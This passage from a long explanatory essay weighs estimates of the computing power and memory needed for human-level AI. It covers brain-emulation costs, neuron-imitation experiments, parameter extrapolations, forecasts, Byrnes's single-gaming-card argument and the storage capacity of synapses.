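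Part of the original claim still holds. Spieler and colleagues found that a close match takes between 10 and 20 memory units, far more than the usual simple models of a neuron have, and that accuracy drops significantly without the hidden layer. So the simulated cell does more than add up its inputs. A single leaky memory neuron can also learn a difficult task. One with about 100,000 parameters viewed an image of some 16,000 pixels one pixel at a time and judged whether a path joined two dots. It was right 77% of the time. A standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models, failed to learn the task at all. But this model neuron was larger than the one that imitated the pyramidal cell, and it learned by a method that biologists don't think neurons can use. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from it about what biological neurons can learn.

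It is also unclear how much of a neuron's complexity the brain uses. The networks had to reproduce a cell's response to random input, which is a much stricter requirement than reproducing what the cell contributes to thought. Byrnes compares this kind of modelling to multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator.

Fruit flies offer a more direct test. Researchers have modelled the fly's whole brain using its wiring diagram and very simple units. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that such models reproduce known circuit dynamics. Models that leave out the details inside each neuron should do badly if those details are essential, so this is moderate evidence against the view that every neuron needs its own deep network. But reproducing some known circuits is much less than reproducing everything a fly does,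 and fly neurons may be a poor guide to ours if even rat neurons are easier to imitate than human ones.

### What it would cost to copy a brain

The highest hardware figures come from people who want to emulate a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate how this differs from imitating a person's behaviour with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

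Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study lists levels of detail at which one could copy a brain and the computing power needed to run each in real time. The table groups the levels that deal with the cell's chemistry.

| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron populations | The average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking network | Each neuron's spikes and each synapse's strength | 10^18 |
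| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in the separate parts of each neuron | 10^22 |
| Cell chemistry | Small molecules, proteins and the complexes they form | 10^25 to 10^30 |
| Single molecules | The random behaviour of individual molecules | 10^43 |

Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 for matching the brain's performance equals the figure for the least demanding level here, even though he arrived at it by counting individual spikes. The spiking level requires 1,000 times more computation partly because simulations of this kind usually update every synapse at every time step.

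According to Zanichelli and colleagues, which level is detailed enough is still a central unresolved question. An engineer who doesn't know which details matter has to include them all to be safe. The figures at the bottom of the table assume this approach, so they are almost no guide to the least hardware that would do. The leaky memory neuron suggests that even a faithful copy could need much less computation than the table implies. It reproduces a cell's spikes without calculating the currents that cause them, and it needs 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain, about a ten-thousandth of what the electrophysiological level requires.

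A copy also has to fit in memory. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which chips can pass data to one another) have replaced raw processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal brains.

In a worked example in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a computer engineer who works on AI chips assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, and updated every connection 1,000 times a second. That takes 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second, and about 17 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips could do it at their top speed. But at one byte per connection, the weights take up 68 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing them requires 850 chips, 50 times as many as the arithmetic requires. And once the model is spread over hundreds of chips, a spike on one chip may have to reach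 neurons on many others within a millisecond.

Another commenter on the same post argued that ordinary chips also waste much of their arithmetic. Graphics chips reach their top speed only when they multiply dense grids of numbers, with every input connected to every output, but the brain's wiring is sparse. He estimated that at least nine in ten of the possible local connections in the cortex don't exist. A dense grid still has to store each missing connection as a zero and multiply by it, so the 10^14 real synapses become 10^15 entries. At 100 updates a second, that requires 10^17 FLOP/s. He also calculated that fetching the weights fast enough would take about 100 RTX 4090s.

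These are good reasons to expect a neuron-by-neuron copy to need far more than one gaming card. They are weaker reasons to expect the same of a brain-like system that does the same job with a different layout. Byrnes replied that a program does not need a virtual counterpart for every biological neuron, and that a programmer might replace a tightly connected group of 100 neurons with a single piece of code.

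Simulations have now reached roughly human size. Zanichelli and colleagues describe feasibility studies that use simplified biophysics and large clusters of graphics chips to approach the scale of the human brain. In 2024 a group at Fudan University in Shanghai reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons and up to 47.8 trillion synapses, based on scans of a human brain and running on 14,012 chips. It reproduced the changes in blood oxygen that a scanner picks up in a person at rest, and it responded to images in a visual task, but a person can do a far wider range of tasks.

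These models also lack the right data, so the shortfall doesn't show that 14,012 chips are too few. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole human brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note that even for small animals, scientists very rarely have both the wiring and the activity of the same individual, and they cannot yet work out what a circuit does from its structure alone. Most models also leave out neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that changes how whole circuits behave. A machine could have more than enough hardware for human-level intelligence and still do nothing intelligent if its connections had the wrong strengths.

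### Counting parameters instead

Others reach high figures by asking how large an artificial network would have to be. Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Foundation Models*, start from the brain's 10^14 synapses. Since a biological neuron behaves in much more complex ways than an artificial one, they think it reasonable to suppose that human-level intelligence may require 10^15 parameters, or perhaps 10^18 or even 10^21. They say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models. Their paper proposes a new kind of hardware, with a trained network built permanently into a material such as glass, and the argument from biology is one of three reasons they give for wanting it.

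A network with 10^18 parameters would be awkward to run on ordinary computers. At one byte per parameter, it would fill an exabyte, or a million terabytes. Storing it in today's densest flash memory would take about 250 square metres of chip. Reading the whole network once over a connection that carries a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days.

The step from 10^14 synapses to 10^18 parameters depends on how many parameters each synapse is worth, and the imitation experiments offer a rough check. The convolutional network used 10 million parameters for a cell with 1,278 inputs, or about 8,000 per input. At that rate, 10^14 synapses would need nearly 10^18 parameters. The smallest model in the earlier table used about six per input, which gives 6 × 10^14. Even that may be too many, since neurons of the same type might share some of their settings. The best current evidence about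 single neurons therefore supports a figure near the bottom of Wright's range. Reaching 10^21 would take 10 million parameters per synapse, and these experiments give no evidence for that many.

In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error*, Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) get even larger numbers without basing them on the brain. They measure how many wrong answers a system gives before it reaches the right one. In their data, the chance of exactly x failures falls roughly as 1/x^α. If α is 2, a run of 100 failures is 100 times rarer than a run of 10, and if α is 3, it is 1,000 times rarer. When α is above 3, both the average number of failures and its variance are finite in the mathematical model. They call this the Autonomous Level because such a system could find solutions reliably without supervision.

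They then measured α for the Qwen2.5 family of language models, which have between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. On logarithmic scales, α rose with size in roughly a straight line, so they extended the line to see where it reached 3. The extended line reached 3 at about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, about 10^21 for answering factual questions and writing academic papers, and about 10^26 for general internet text. Chips to hold a network with 10^26 parameters would cost 40 million times Apple's market value.

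Zhan and colleagues extend the line far beyond their data. The largest model they tested is 144 times the size of the smallest, while 10^18 parameters is 14 million times the size of the largest, so a small error in the slope would change the answer by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that on most tasks the curve already bends downwards among the larger models. If the bend continues, α might reach 3 only at much larger sizes, or never. They assume that better training will bring large models back to the line, but it could also raise the whole line, and in their own comparison newer models tended to outperform older ones. We can't infer from a line through one family of models how large a better-designed system would have to be.

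The bigger problem is that the test can count good answers as failures. For written answers, the researchers show the model the beginning of a text that a person wrote and count how many words it ranks above the word the person wrote next. Each of those words counts as a failure, even if it is equally good. The researchers assume that the number of failures before any correct answer is proportional to the number before the person's word, but they say they have not verified this.

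Zhan and colleagues found that the models did worse on sums for schoolchildren than on problems from mathematics competitions, and they take this as a difference between human and artificial intelligence. A simpler explanation is that the two tests had different formats. On the sums, a model had to produce the final number, while on the competition problems it saw the human solution so far and only had to continue it.

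Since then, AI has progressed a great deal in the fields to which they assigned 10^18 parameters. By 2026, AI systems were solving research-level mathematics problems and writing large amounts of working software, although the largest networks have only about 10^12 parameters by Wright's estimate. A system can therefore do advanced mathematics and programming while being far smaller than the size at which the curve reaches the Autonomous Level. This doesn't refute the curve, which measures how well a model guesses someone else's next word. Today's systems can work through a problem at length and test their code before they answer, which the ranking of single words doesn't measure.

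An even simpler objection to 10^26 as an estimate of what human-level intelligence requires is that a human brain has at most about 10^15 synapses, so each would have to be worth 100 billion parameters. The researchers' experiments cover only AI systems, and they acknowledge that people may not reach the Autonomous Level on some tasks either. Their standard for general text is probably well above human level, since it is hard to imagine anyone reliably guessing the next word of an arbitrary web page.

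### What forecasters expect

Since 2019, Metaculus has collected forecasts of the computing power needed to match human intelligence. In *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?*, Aguirre (2019) asked how many FLOP/s it would take to replicate human-level intelligence at about human speed, assuming that by 2075 someone has built a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test, or a computer system that equals human intelligence. The median forecast was 3 × 10^17 in January 2023. By November 2025, it had fallen to 1.6 × 10^17, with 126 forecasters, on Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019).

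That median is 160 times Carlsmith's 10^15, but the forecasters disagree widely. The middle half of their combined forecast runs from 3.5 × 10^14 to 5.4 × 10^19, a factor of about 150,000. The question may stay open until 2075, so they have had no feedback from it on their reasoning. Forecasters can also have quite different machines in mind, such as a brain emulation or a system running a clever new algorithm, and the median falls between them. A quarter of the probability lies below 3.5 × 10^14, which five RTX 4090s can exceed at full speed, and 7% lies below 10^12.

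## The view that far less than a brain would do

Some people think a well-designed machine could match human intelligence with far less computing power than most of the estimates so far suggest. The hardware they say would be enough ranges from a chip made in 1982 to a gaming card tens of millions of times faster.

### From a 1982 chip to a gaming card

Yudkowsky made the boldest claims, in a discussion with the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how much more existing hardware could do with better algorithms. He thought a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could probably run human-level intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He said the resulting system might have poorer fine motor control, "or maybe not, I don't know". His remark about the 1995 home computer was a guess at what human designers could achieve. Byrnes quoted both remarks in *Thoughts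 on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* and knew of no written justification for either.

A fast 286 ran at 12.5 megahertz and took seven clock cycles to add two whole numbers, so it could do just under 2 million additions per second. Even the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13 FLOP/s, is more than five million times higher. A typical home computer in 1995 could do roughly 10^8 simple operations per second, or one 100,000th of 10^13. If Yudkowsky is right, intelligence needs only a tiny fraction of the computing that Carlsmith attributes to the brain.

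Yudkowsky thought the right algorithm might succeed on an old PC, while the wrong one might fail even on hardware equivalent to a brain. He was not talking about present methods. When he and Ngo discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, he doubted that simply enlarging its design to 3 × 10^14 parameters, roughly one for each synapse in the brain, would produce human-equivalent performance.

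One critic tested the 286 claim by calculating how long the chip would take to catch a ball. The critic assumed it would need three black-and-white images, each 320 by 240 pixels, to work out the ball's path. A very simple filter does nine multiplications and nine additions per pixel, which takes 180 clock cycles. Each image would therefore take 1.1 seconds, and the ball would land before the chip had finished the second one. A programmer with computer vision experience replied that nobody with so little computing power would filter every pixel. A program could check one pixel in 16 to find the large objects, then follow the ball in a small window. By the critic's figures, that first pass would take about 0.07 seconds.

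Memory is a harder problem, because a 286 can address at most 16 megabytes, about as much as thirty novels stored as plain text. Byrnes suspects that the world is too complicated for anything to do what a person does with so little stored knowledge, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge each time it is needed. This objection also applies to Yudkowsky's more modest claim, because a typical home computer in 1995 had 8 or 16 megabytes of working memory. Its hard disk held several hundred megabytes more but was slow to read.

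In 2018, Christiano made the more cautious point that a computation designed for chess can beat people even if its "brain" is much smaller than an insect's. Byrnes checked this by using other people's guesses about a similar program to estimate that superhuman chess takes a network of fewer than 50 million parameters. A honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses, so the chess network is at least 20 times smaller if one parameter counts as one synapse.

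The comparison looks different in operations per second. If we apply Carlsmith's firing rates and FLOP per spike to the billion synapses in a bee's brain, the brain does the equivalent of 10^8 to 10^11 FLOP/s. By Moravec's figures, Deep Blue used the equivalent of 3 × 10^12 instructions per second to beat Kasparov. Chess programs have become far more efficient since then, but they still examine many positions before each move, and a parameter count doesn't include this repeated computation.

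Christiano was mainly interested in science. He thought it makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but that nobody knows how much better. He found it conceivable that a system only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would outcompete people at both by a wide margin. He also thought it a safe guess that an artificial brain ten times smaller than a human one could dramatically speed up technological progress, and plausible that one 100 or 1,000 times smaller could.

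This is a lower standard than human-level general intelligence, since such a system might be very bad at comforting a friend or running a meeting. Chess is also an unusually favourable example. Its rules are fixed, and a program can try a move with very little computation, whereas a chemist often has to run an experiment to find out whether an idea works. Christiano's argument gives a good reason to think that people are inefficient at some intellectual tasks, but his figures for science are guesses.

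### Byrnes's calculation for one card

Byrnes makes the most modest claim of the three and is the only one to explain how he reached it. Besides his 75% for a single RTX 4090, he gives 85% to an easier version, in which a high-end gaming PC on sale in 2033 has to reach only a fifth of human speed.

His calculation follows Carlsmith's, with lower numbers and some further savings.

| Step | Byrnes's figure | What supports it |
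|---|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^14 per second | Published synapse counts and firing rates |
| Computing per spike | 1 FLOP | One paper about dendrites, which he calls suggestive |
| Saving from programming the brain's algorithm directly | Perhaps a factor of 100 | Analogies; he says he gives no justification for the size |
| Saving from leaving out smell and other irrelevant work | A small factor, perhaps 2 | His judgement |
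| Saving from a design better suited to science | Larger, but uncertain | People have evolved very little since science began |

The first step has the most evidence. Carlsmith allows up to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. Byrnes prefers the lower synapse count, 10^14, which reduces this tenfold. He also thinks the average firing rate is closer to 0.1 than to 1 per second, since the cells that fire fastest are small and have little effect on an average taken over synapses. With both lower values, the total is 10^13 per second.

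For the second step, he relies on a paper about what dendrites might contribute to the algorithm of a large cortical cell. He sums up its conclusion as "it's basically just some ANDs and ORs". A logical AND requires far less circuitry than a FLOP requires, so one FLOP per spike would be a generous estimate. But he strongly suspects that dendrites do other things.

Experiments on imitating single neurons suggest that a machine that had to reproduce the output of every cell would probably need much more than the 10^14 FLOP/s Byrnes allows. The smallest model in the earlier table takes about 16 million FLOP/s to reproduce one cortical cell's spikes, whereas dividing 10^14 FLOP/s among 86 billion neurons leaves only about 1,200 FLOP/s for each. The model recalculates the cell every millisecond, but that explains only part of the gap.

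He answers that a machine doesn't have to reproduce every cell. He compares this to simulating a pocket calculator's chip on a laptop. The laptop has to track at least thousands of transistors and wires, when it could multiply the numbers directly in a few clock cycles. He thinks someone who understood the brain's learning algorithm could likewise write it as an ordinary program.

The article his Super Nintendo example comes from also describes a program that simulates every transistor in very old arcade games. In 2011, the fastest computer available couldn't run even Pong, a 1972 game, at full speed this way.

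These examples show that copying a machine in detail takes far more computing than getting the same result, but not that the result takes less computing than the original machine did. The good-enough copies of the Super Nintendo still needed a PC with about eight times the console's clock speed. One FLOP per spike is already far from a detailed copy, since it leaves out nearly everything that happens inside the cell. Saving another factor of 100 would mean doing without the equivalent of 99 in every 100 spikes. The pocket calculator isn't evidence that this is possible, though it may be, since neurons are noisy and often duplicate each other's work.

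Byrnes's conclusion needs either this large saving or the low figure per spike, but not both. At one FLOP per spike, the top of his range for spikes comes to 10^14 FLOP/s without the saving, and the card can do 8.3 × 10^13. He calls 10^14 a very conservative ceiling because any savings would lower it. If each spike needed 100 FLOP, the full hundredfold saving would bring the total back to 10^14.

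Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes doubts that AI will use dramatically better methods than the brain's. When people propose a new design for intelligence, he usually thinks the brain already works that way or does something better. His estimate of the hardware needed is low mainly because he thinks the brain does little computing. He thinks the choice of hardware could matter more than any waste in the brain's methods, because the same algorithm may suit chips better than neurons. For example, he regards the whole cerebellum as a workaround for the slowness of nerve signals.

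Byrnes also compares the brain with GPT-3. One forward and backward pass through GPT-3, as in training, takes about 3 × 10^11 FLOP. He guesses that a tenth of the cortex does similar work with language and concepts, and that a thought takes about 0.3 seconds. If the whole cortex runs at 10^14 FLOP/s, a thought takes 3 × 10^12 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3 uses. A commenter put GPT-3 nearer to 8 × 10^11 FLOP, and pointed out that if the brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a thought takes only 3 × 10^11, which would make the brain more efficient than GPT-3. Nobody knows whether one pass through GPT-3 is equivalent to one human thought, so the comparison is weak evidence of which is more efficient.

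A computer engineer who works on self-driving cars doubted such low figures for a more practical reason. He reported that recognising objects in images from a few full-resolution cameras takes 3 to 4 × 10^14 operations per second, several times what Byrnes allows for the entire brain, and still gives worse results than a person. But a car's computer analyses every camera image in full, while people see sharply only in a circle about one degree across. The classifier in Carlsmith's estimate needs only about 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. The figure for vision therefore depends heavily on how much of the scene a system examines closely.

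Byrnes lists the ways he might be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more. He thinks the most likely is that researchers will miss an important principle that the brain uses. They might still reach human-level intelligence by brute force, but only with many orders of magnitude more computing. The second possibility is that there are problems he, or everyone, has failed to think of. The third is that he is mistaken about memory, in which case a machine may need 10 to 100 terabytes to store something for every synapse.

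Byrnes gives less weight to the possibility that researchers find a needlessly complicated algorithm and don't notice that only a small part of it is needed. Something like this happened with attention, the central operation in today's language models. Researchers used it alongside other components for years before a 2017 paper showed that they could drop most of those components. Byrnes expects someone to find such a simplification within three years. His last doubt comes from Cannell, who thinks training such a system would require the memory of about 1,000 GPUs. Cannell's comments on a draft persuaded Byrnes to lower his probabilities a little.

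The missing principle and the needlessly complicated algorithm are failures of understanding. In either case, a single card might still be enough with the right program, even if every system anyone had built needed a data centre. If Byrnes is wrong about memory, one card would be too small unless someone found an algorithm that works quite differently from the brain's.

### Whether intelligence has a simple core

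Programmers can write the brain's algorithm directly only if they understand it. In an earlier post, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes (2020) argues that working out what a circuit does can be much easier than working out how. His example is a group of about thirty neurons that controls the stomach muscles of lobsters and other crustaceans. Neuroscientists have its complete wiring diagram and have studied it for decades, but they still can't fully explain how it works. The circuit produces a steady rhythm, and Byrnes says he could program one in a single line of code.

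An example in the same post suggests the opposite. In 1996, the engineer Adrian Thompson used simulated evolution to design a circuit on a reprogrammable chip. The circuit had just 37 logic gates, which seemed too few for the job it did. It relied on odd physical effects and behaved differently on supposedly identical chips. Byrnes uses it to show how hard evolved systems are to understand. But a conventional circuit for the same job might well need more parts, so an engineer who understands what an evolved system does can't necessarily do it with less.

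Byrnes is most confident about the cortex. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he argues that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that nobody has discovered yet and that today's language models lack. He gives three main reasons. The cortex is a more or less uniform learning system, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. The instructions for building a brain have to fit into a rather small genome. And humans mastered farming, physics and rocketry with a single brain design that has changed little since our common ancestor with chimpanzees and did not evolve for any of those tasks.

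Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each carrying up to two bits, so it can hold at most 750 megabytes. Identifying one of the brain's 86 billion neurons takes about 37 bits. Listing the target neuron for each of 10^14 connections would therefore take more than 400 terabytes, over half a million times the genome's capacity. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. Genes can't specify each connection individually, so they must contain more compact rules for growing the brain's wiring.

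Zador drew a different conclusion from this than Byrnes does. He argued in 2019 that animals are born with many of their abilities, and that evolution has compressed the necessary wiring rules into the genome. On his view, the genome holds the results of a very long search, and a general learning method is only part of what it contains. The genome's size is compatible with both views. At 750 megabytes, it is tiny compared with a wiring diagram, but it could hold the text of several hundred long books, which leaves room for a lot of specialised machinery. Byrnes accepts that there is some fine-tuning, but thinks a small team of programmers could reproduce what matters by trial and error.

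The evidence on the cortex is also mixed. Different areas do different jobs, and they sit in roughly the same places in most people. Byrnes himself uses brain scans and studies of brain damage to locate language and general knowledge in particular areas. The cortex could still use one learning method throughout if each area specialises because of the input it receives. When blind people read Braille, parts of the cortex that normally handle vision become active, which supports this explanation.

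But a uniform cortex would still need the right connections between its areas from the start. In the comments on *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes agrees and adds that older parts of the brain have to guide the cortex, for instance by marking human speech as worth attending to. One reader who had modelled the basal ganglia, a set of structures beneath the cortex, suspected that the cortex does roughly what language models already do, and that these models mainly lack any equivalent of the regions below the cortex. If he is right, the cortex alone doesn't account for what makes human intelligence special.

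Even if the core is simple, it could still need a lot of hardware, because a short description can specify a very large machine. The cortex is an example, if it consists of one modest unit repeated 100 million times. A commenter on the 2020 post argued that the cortex's algorithm probably wouldn't work well in a brain 100 times smaller, for much the same reason that GPT-3 can do things its smaller predecessor GPT-2 can't. Byrnes agreed that human intelligence takes a great many of these units. A simple core makes it more likely that somebody will find the algorithm and write it efficiently, but we can't infer from its simplicity how many operations per second the program will need.

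### What mathematics says about simple learners

A mathematical result seems to rule out a simple core. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg asked whether a short program could learn to predict a wide range of patterns. He considered programs that read a string of zeros and ones and guess the next digit. A program learns a sequence if it makes no mistakes after some point. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

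Legg proved that any predictor able to learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity greater than n − c, where c is a fixed constant.

For any predictor, the proof builds a sequence that the predictor always gets wrong, by running it at each step and writing down the opposite of its guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses 0 first and afterwards always repeats the previous digit. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next digit is 0. The sequence continues 1, 0, 1, 0, and the predictor gets every digit wrong. The program that writes the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor plus an instruction to reverse each guess. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that succeeds on every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have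 a complexity of about n.

The limit holds even with unlimited computing time and data. Legg showed that it is nearly exact, because a predictor only slightly more complex than n is enough. He also pointed out that the argument works for measures of complexity that include computing time or memory, because reversing a digit takes almost no extra time or memory. So a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence a given computer can generate needs roughly as much computing power as that computer.

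But human-level intelligence doesn't require mastering every sequence, which people can't do either. Anyone who could predict a person's guesses exactly could defeat that person in the same way. The theorem also doesn't establish how complex a predictor must be to handle the patterns people actually meet, so it gives no figure for the least hardware that would match a human. It does rule out a single short program that can learn everything, but Byrnes doesn't claim that one exists. His existence proof is the brain, and the genome that builds it has room for about 6 billion bits of complexity.

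Other results in the same paper are more favourable to simple learners. A short program can learn some sequences vastly more complex than itself, such as a random string of any length repeated forever. Legg also proved that one short, fixed program can eventually learn every sequence that anyone could compute in a reasonable time. This time limit is very loose, allowing up to 2^n steps to produce the nth digit, so the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute.

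This short program works by brute force. After seeing n digits, it runs every possible program up to n digits long, each for 2^(n+1) steps, and uses one that fits the digits so far. After 100 digits, a single prediction requires about 6 × 10^60 steps. At 10^14 steps per second, that would take far longer than the age of the universe. So a simple and extremely general learner exists in theory, but no computer could run it in practice. It is difficult to find one that is also fast, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a gaming card would be enough to run it.

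### Why nobody has found it yet

Companies have spent enormous sums on AI, so if a much leaner design were possible, we might expect one of them to have found it by now. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes associates this objection with Christiano and partly concedes it, agreeing that potentially very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. But he lists exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became known in 2025.

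The suitcase is a weak comparison, because few people were trying hard to improve luggage. His example from mathematics is better. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, has long carried a million-dollar prize, which was still unclaimed in 2025. A proof may still be short, since many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them. Similarly, researchers were confused for decades about how to infer causes from data, until the computer scientist Judea Pearl and others produced a simple framework.

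His main answer is the cortex, a learning algorithm that demonstrably works. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about it. If any of them were correct and complete, somebody could turn it into a program that does what the cortex does, but the existing simulations are only toy models. So researchers have failed to discover at least one powerful algorithm despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

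This is a good answer to the claim that nothing important remains to be found. It supports the claim about the gaming card only if Byrnes has also estimated the brain's computation correctly, because the algorithm we know to exist runs on a whole brain. It does not support the claim about the 1995 home computer, since nobody has seen human-level intelligence run on such a machine.

One commenter accepts that a new method might appear but disputes that it would need little computing from the start. He expects weaker versions to come first, probably combined with language models and running on very large clusters of chips. He points out that the central ideas behind language models would fit into a 30-page guide, yet they took many years to develop. He imagines a new method that at first needs 1,000 times more computing than a person uses over a lifetime of learning, and only gradually catches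 up with the brain.

His figure is for training, but the same problem could arise for running a system, and Byrnes allows only three years for improvements. In the discussion about the 286, Ngo cited an OpenAI analysis in which better algorithms brought a 44-fold improvement over seven years. At that pace, three years would bring only a fivefold improvement, and a 1,000-fold one would take about 13 years. Byrnes expects much faster progress. He guesses that getting from the new method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research, mainly because he thinks the core is simple. If progress is no faster than in OpenAI's analysis, a single card could be enough in principle but still be far too small three years after the method became known.

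## How much a human-level system must store

A gaming card could be fast enough to run a human-level system and still have far too little memory for one. Graphics chips also calculate much faster than they fetch data. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes quotes Cannell's figures for the best chips of 2022, which could do up to 10^15 low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes per second. To run at full speed, such a chip has to do about a thousand operations with each byte, whereas in older processors the ratio was close to one. Engineers call this limit on fetching data the von Neumann bottleneck, after the standard computer design, which keeps the memory apart from the processor. A chip can get around it by using each number it fetches many times, for instance to answer many users at once. A system that thinks one thought at a time has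 fewer chances to do this. The brain largely avoids the problem because a synapse both stores a value and computes with it.

A human-level system has to fit the contents of a mind in its memory and read them fast enough. Estimates of how much it must store range from about 10^9 to nearly 5 × 10^14 bits. The high estimates are based on how much the brain's synapses could hold, and the low ones on how much a person seems to know.

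### What the synapses could hold

The best-known figure for how much a single synapse can store is 4.7 bits, from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015). The researchers used electron microscope images to reconstruct a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps form new memories. A synapse's strength closely follows the size of the spine it sits on, and the largest spines in the sample had 60 times the volume of the smallest. In a few places, the same nerve fibre made two synapses on the same dendrite. The two synapses in each pair had received the same history of signals, so they should have been equally strong, and any difference between them shows how imprecisely the brain sets a synapse's strength. Across 17 pairs, the typical variation was only about 8%.

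The researchers then worked out how many distinguishable sizes fit between the smallest spine and the largest. They counted two sizes as distinguishable if an ideal observer could tell them apart 69% of the time, which puts each size about 17% above the one below it. Multiplying by 1.17 about 26 times gives 60, the ratio of the largest spine to the smallest, so the range has room for 26 sizes. A choice among 26 options carries 4.7 bits, because 2^4.7 is about 26.

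Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block by a different method and found 24 sizes, or between 4.1 and 4.6 bits. Because the spines were the same, this tests the method more than the biology. Other synapses seem to store less. *Shannon Information of Synaptic Weights Post Induction of Long-Term Potentiation* gives only 5 distinct sizes, or about 2 bits, for the dentate gyrus, another part of the hippocampus. So we should be wary of applying 4.7 bits to the whole brain, although Bartol and colleagues point out that paired spines in a piece of mouse cortex also matched in size.

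Storing 10^14 synapses takes 59 terabytes at 4.7 bits per synapse, or 25 terabytes at 2 bits. Even the lower total is about a thousand times the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory.

But the brain probably can't use all of this capacity. Synapses release their chemicals so unreliably that a synapse's exact strength can't be determined from a single spike. Bartol and colleagues calculated that averaging out this noise to a precision of 8% takes at least 145 to 1,306 spikes, depending on how unreliable the synapse is. At one spike per second, that is between 2 and 22 minutes. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the similar point that an observer who could inspect every synapse might recover all the bits, but a network has to retrieve its memories through the firing of its neurons.

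The multiplication could also give too low a figure. A network can store information in which neurons it connects, as well as in the strength of the connections. If a synapse could have grown onto any of 1,000 neurons, its location holds about 10 bits, twice what its strength holds. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* reports synergy among synapses in one type of model network, meaning that a group of them can hold more information than the sum of what each holds alone.

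### What a person knows

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information people store without counting synapses. He used measurements of how fast people take information into long-term memory and how fast they lose it, and also analysed how much information people need for tasks that depend on memory. His estimates were around 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), or about one bit per second over 30 years. In *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle prefers this approach because the brain is highly redundant and having many synapses doesn't show that they all add to its memory.

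Language seems to need even less storage. Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated in 2019 that an English speaker learns roughly 1.5 megabytes of information about the language, nearly all of it word meanings.

Such figures probably underestimate how much a person has learned. It is fairly easy to test whether someone remembers a picture or the meaning of a word, but much harder to say how many bits it takes to recognise a friend's walk or to know how wet clay behaves. Landauer didn't think a brain could work with only 10^9 bits of hardware. He speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively because their capacity far exceeds what they have to store.

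Byrnes reached a figure in between by comparing people with GPT-3. Its 175 billion parameters fill 700 gigabytes at 32 bits each, and he guesses that they could be compressed to 100 gigabytes with little loss. He also guesses that the compressed model contains 100 times as much about grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip, insects and so on as any one person's memory, so a person would need 1 gigabyte for these subjects. Since he thinks they occupy about a tenth of the cortex, he puts the whole cortex at 10 gigabytes, or roughly a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

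As a check, he notes that a person would have to store 100 bits permanently every second for 25 years to accumulate 10 gigabytes, which seems rather too much to him. Ten gigabytes is also about 80 times Landauer's figure.

The estimate depends mostly on the factor of 100, which Byrnes says could be way off. If GPT-3 held only ten times as much as a person, the same steps would give 100 gigabytes. Scaling up from a tenth of the cortex to all of it assumes that the parts that handle sight, sound and movement store information about as densely as the parts that handle language. Byrnes defends this assumption by pointing to networks that recognise speech, pick out objects in images or control robots. He believes each would compress to less than a gigabyte, and he asks what the hundreds of extra gigabytes in a brain would be for. But he claims only that these networks do their jobs decently, not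 that they do them as well as people.

A commenter on the post objected that the comparison with GPT-3 assumes its conclusion, because GPT-3 doesn't have human-level ability and so its size can't show how much storage that ability takes. Byrnes replied that people's advantage over such models lies mainly in figuring out how to do things they don't yet know how to do, which he attributes to the way the brain learns. He admits that some of this advantage must come from better stored knowledge, such as general lessons from a varied life. He thinks that explanation is mostly wrong but declines to argue the point, so the objection still has a good deal of force.

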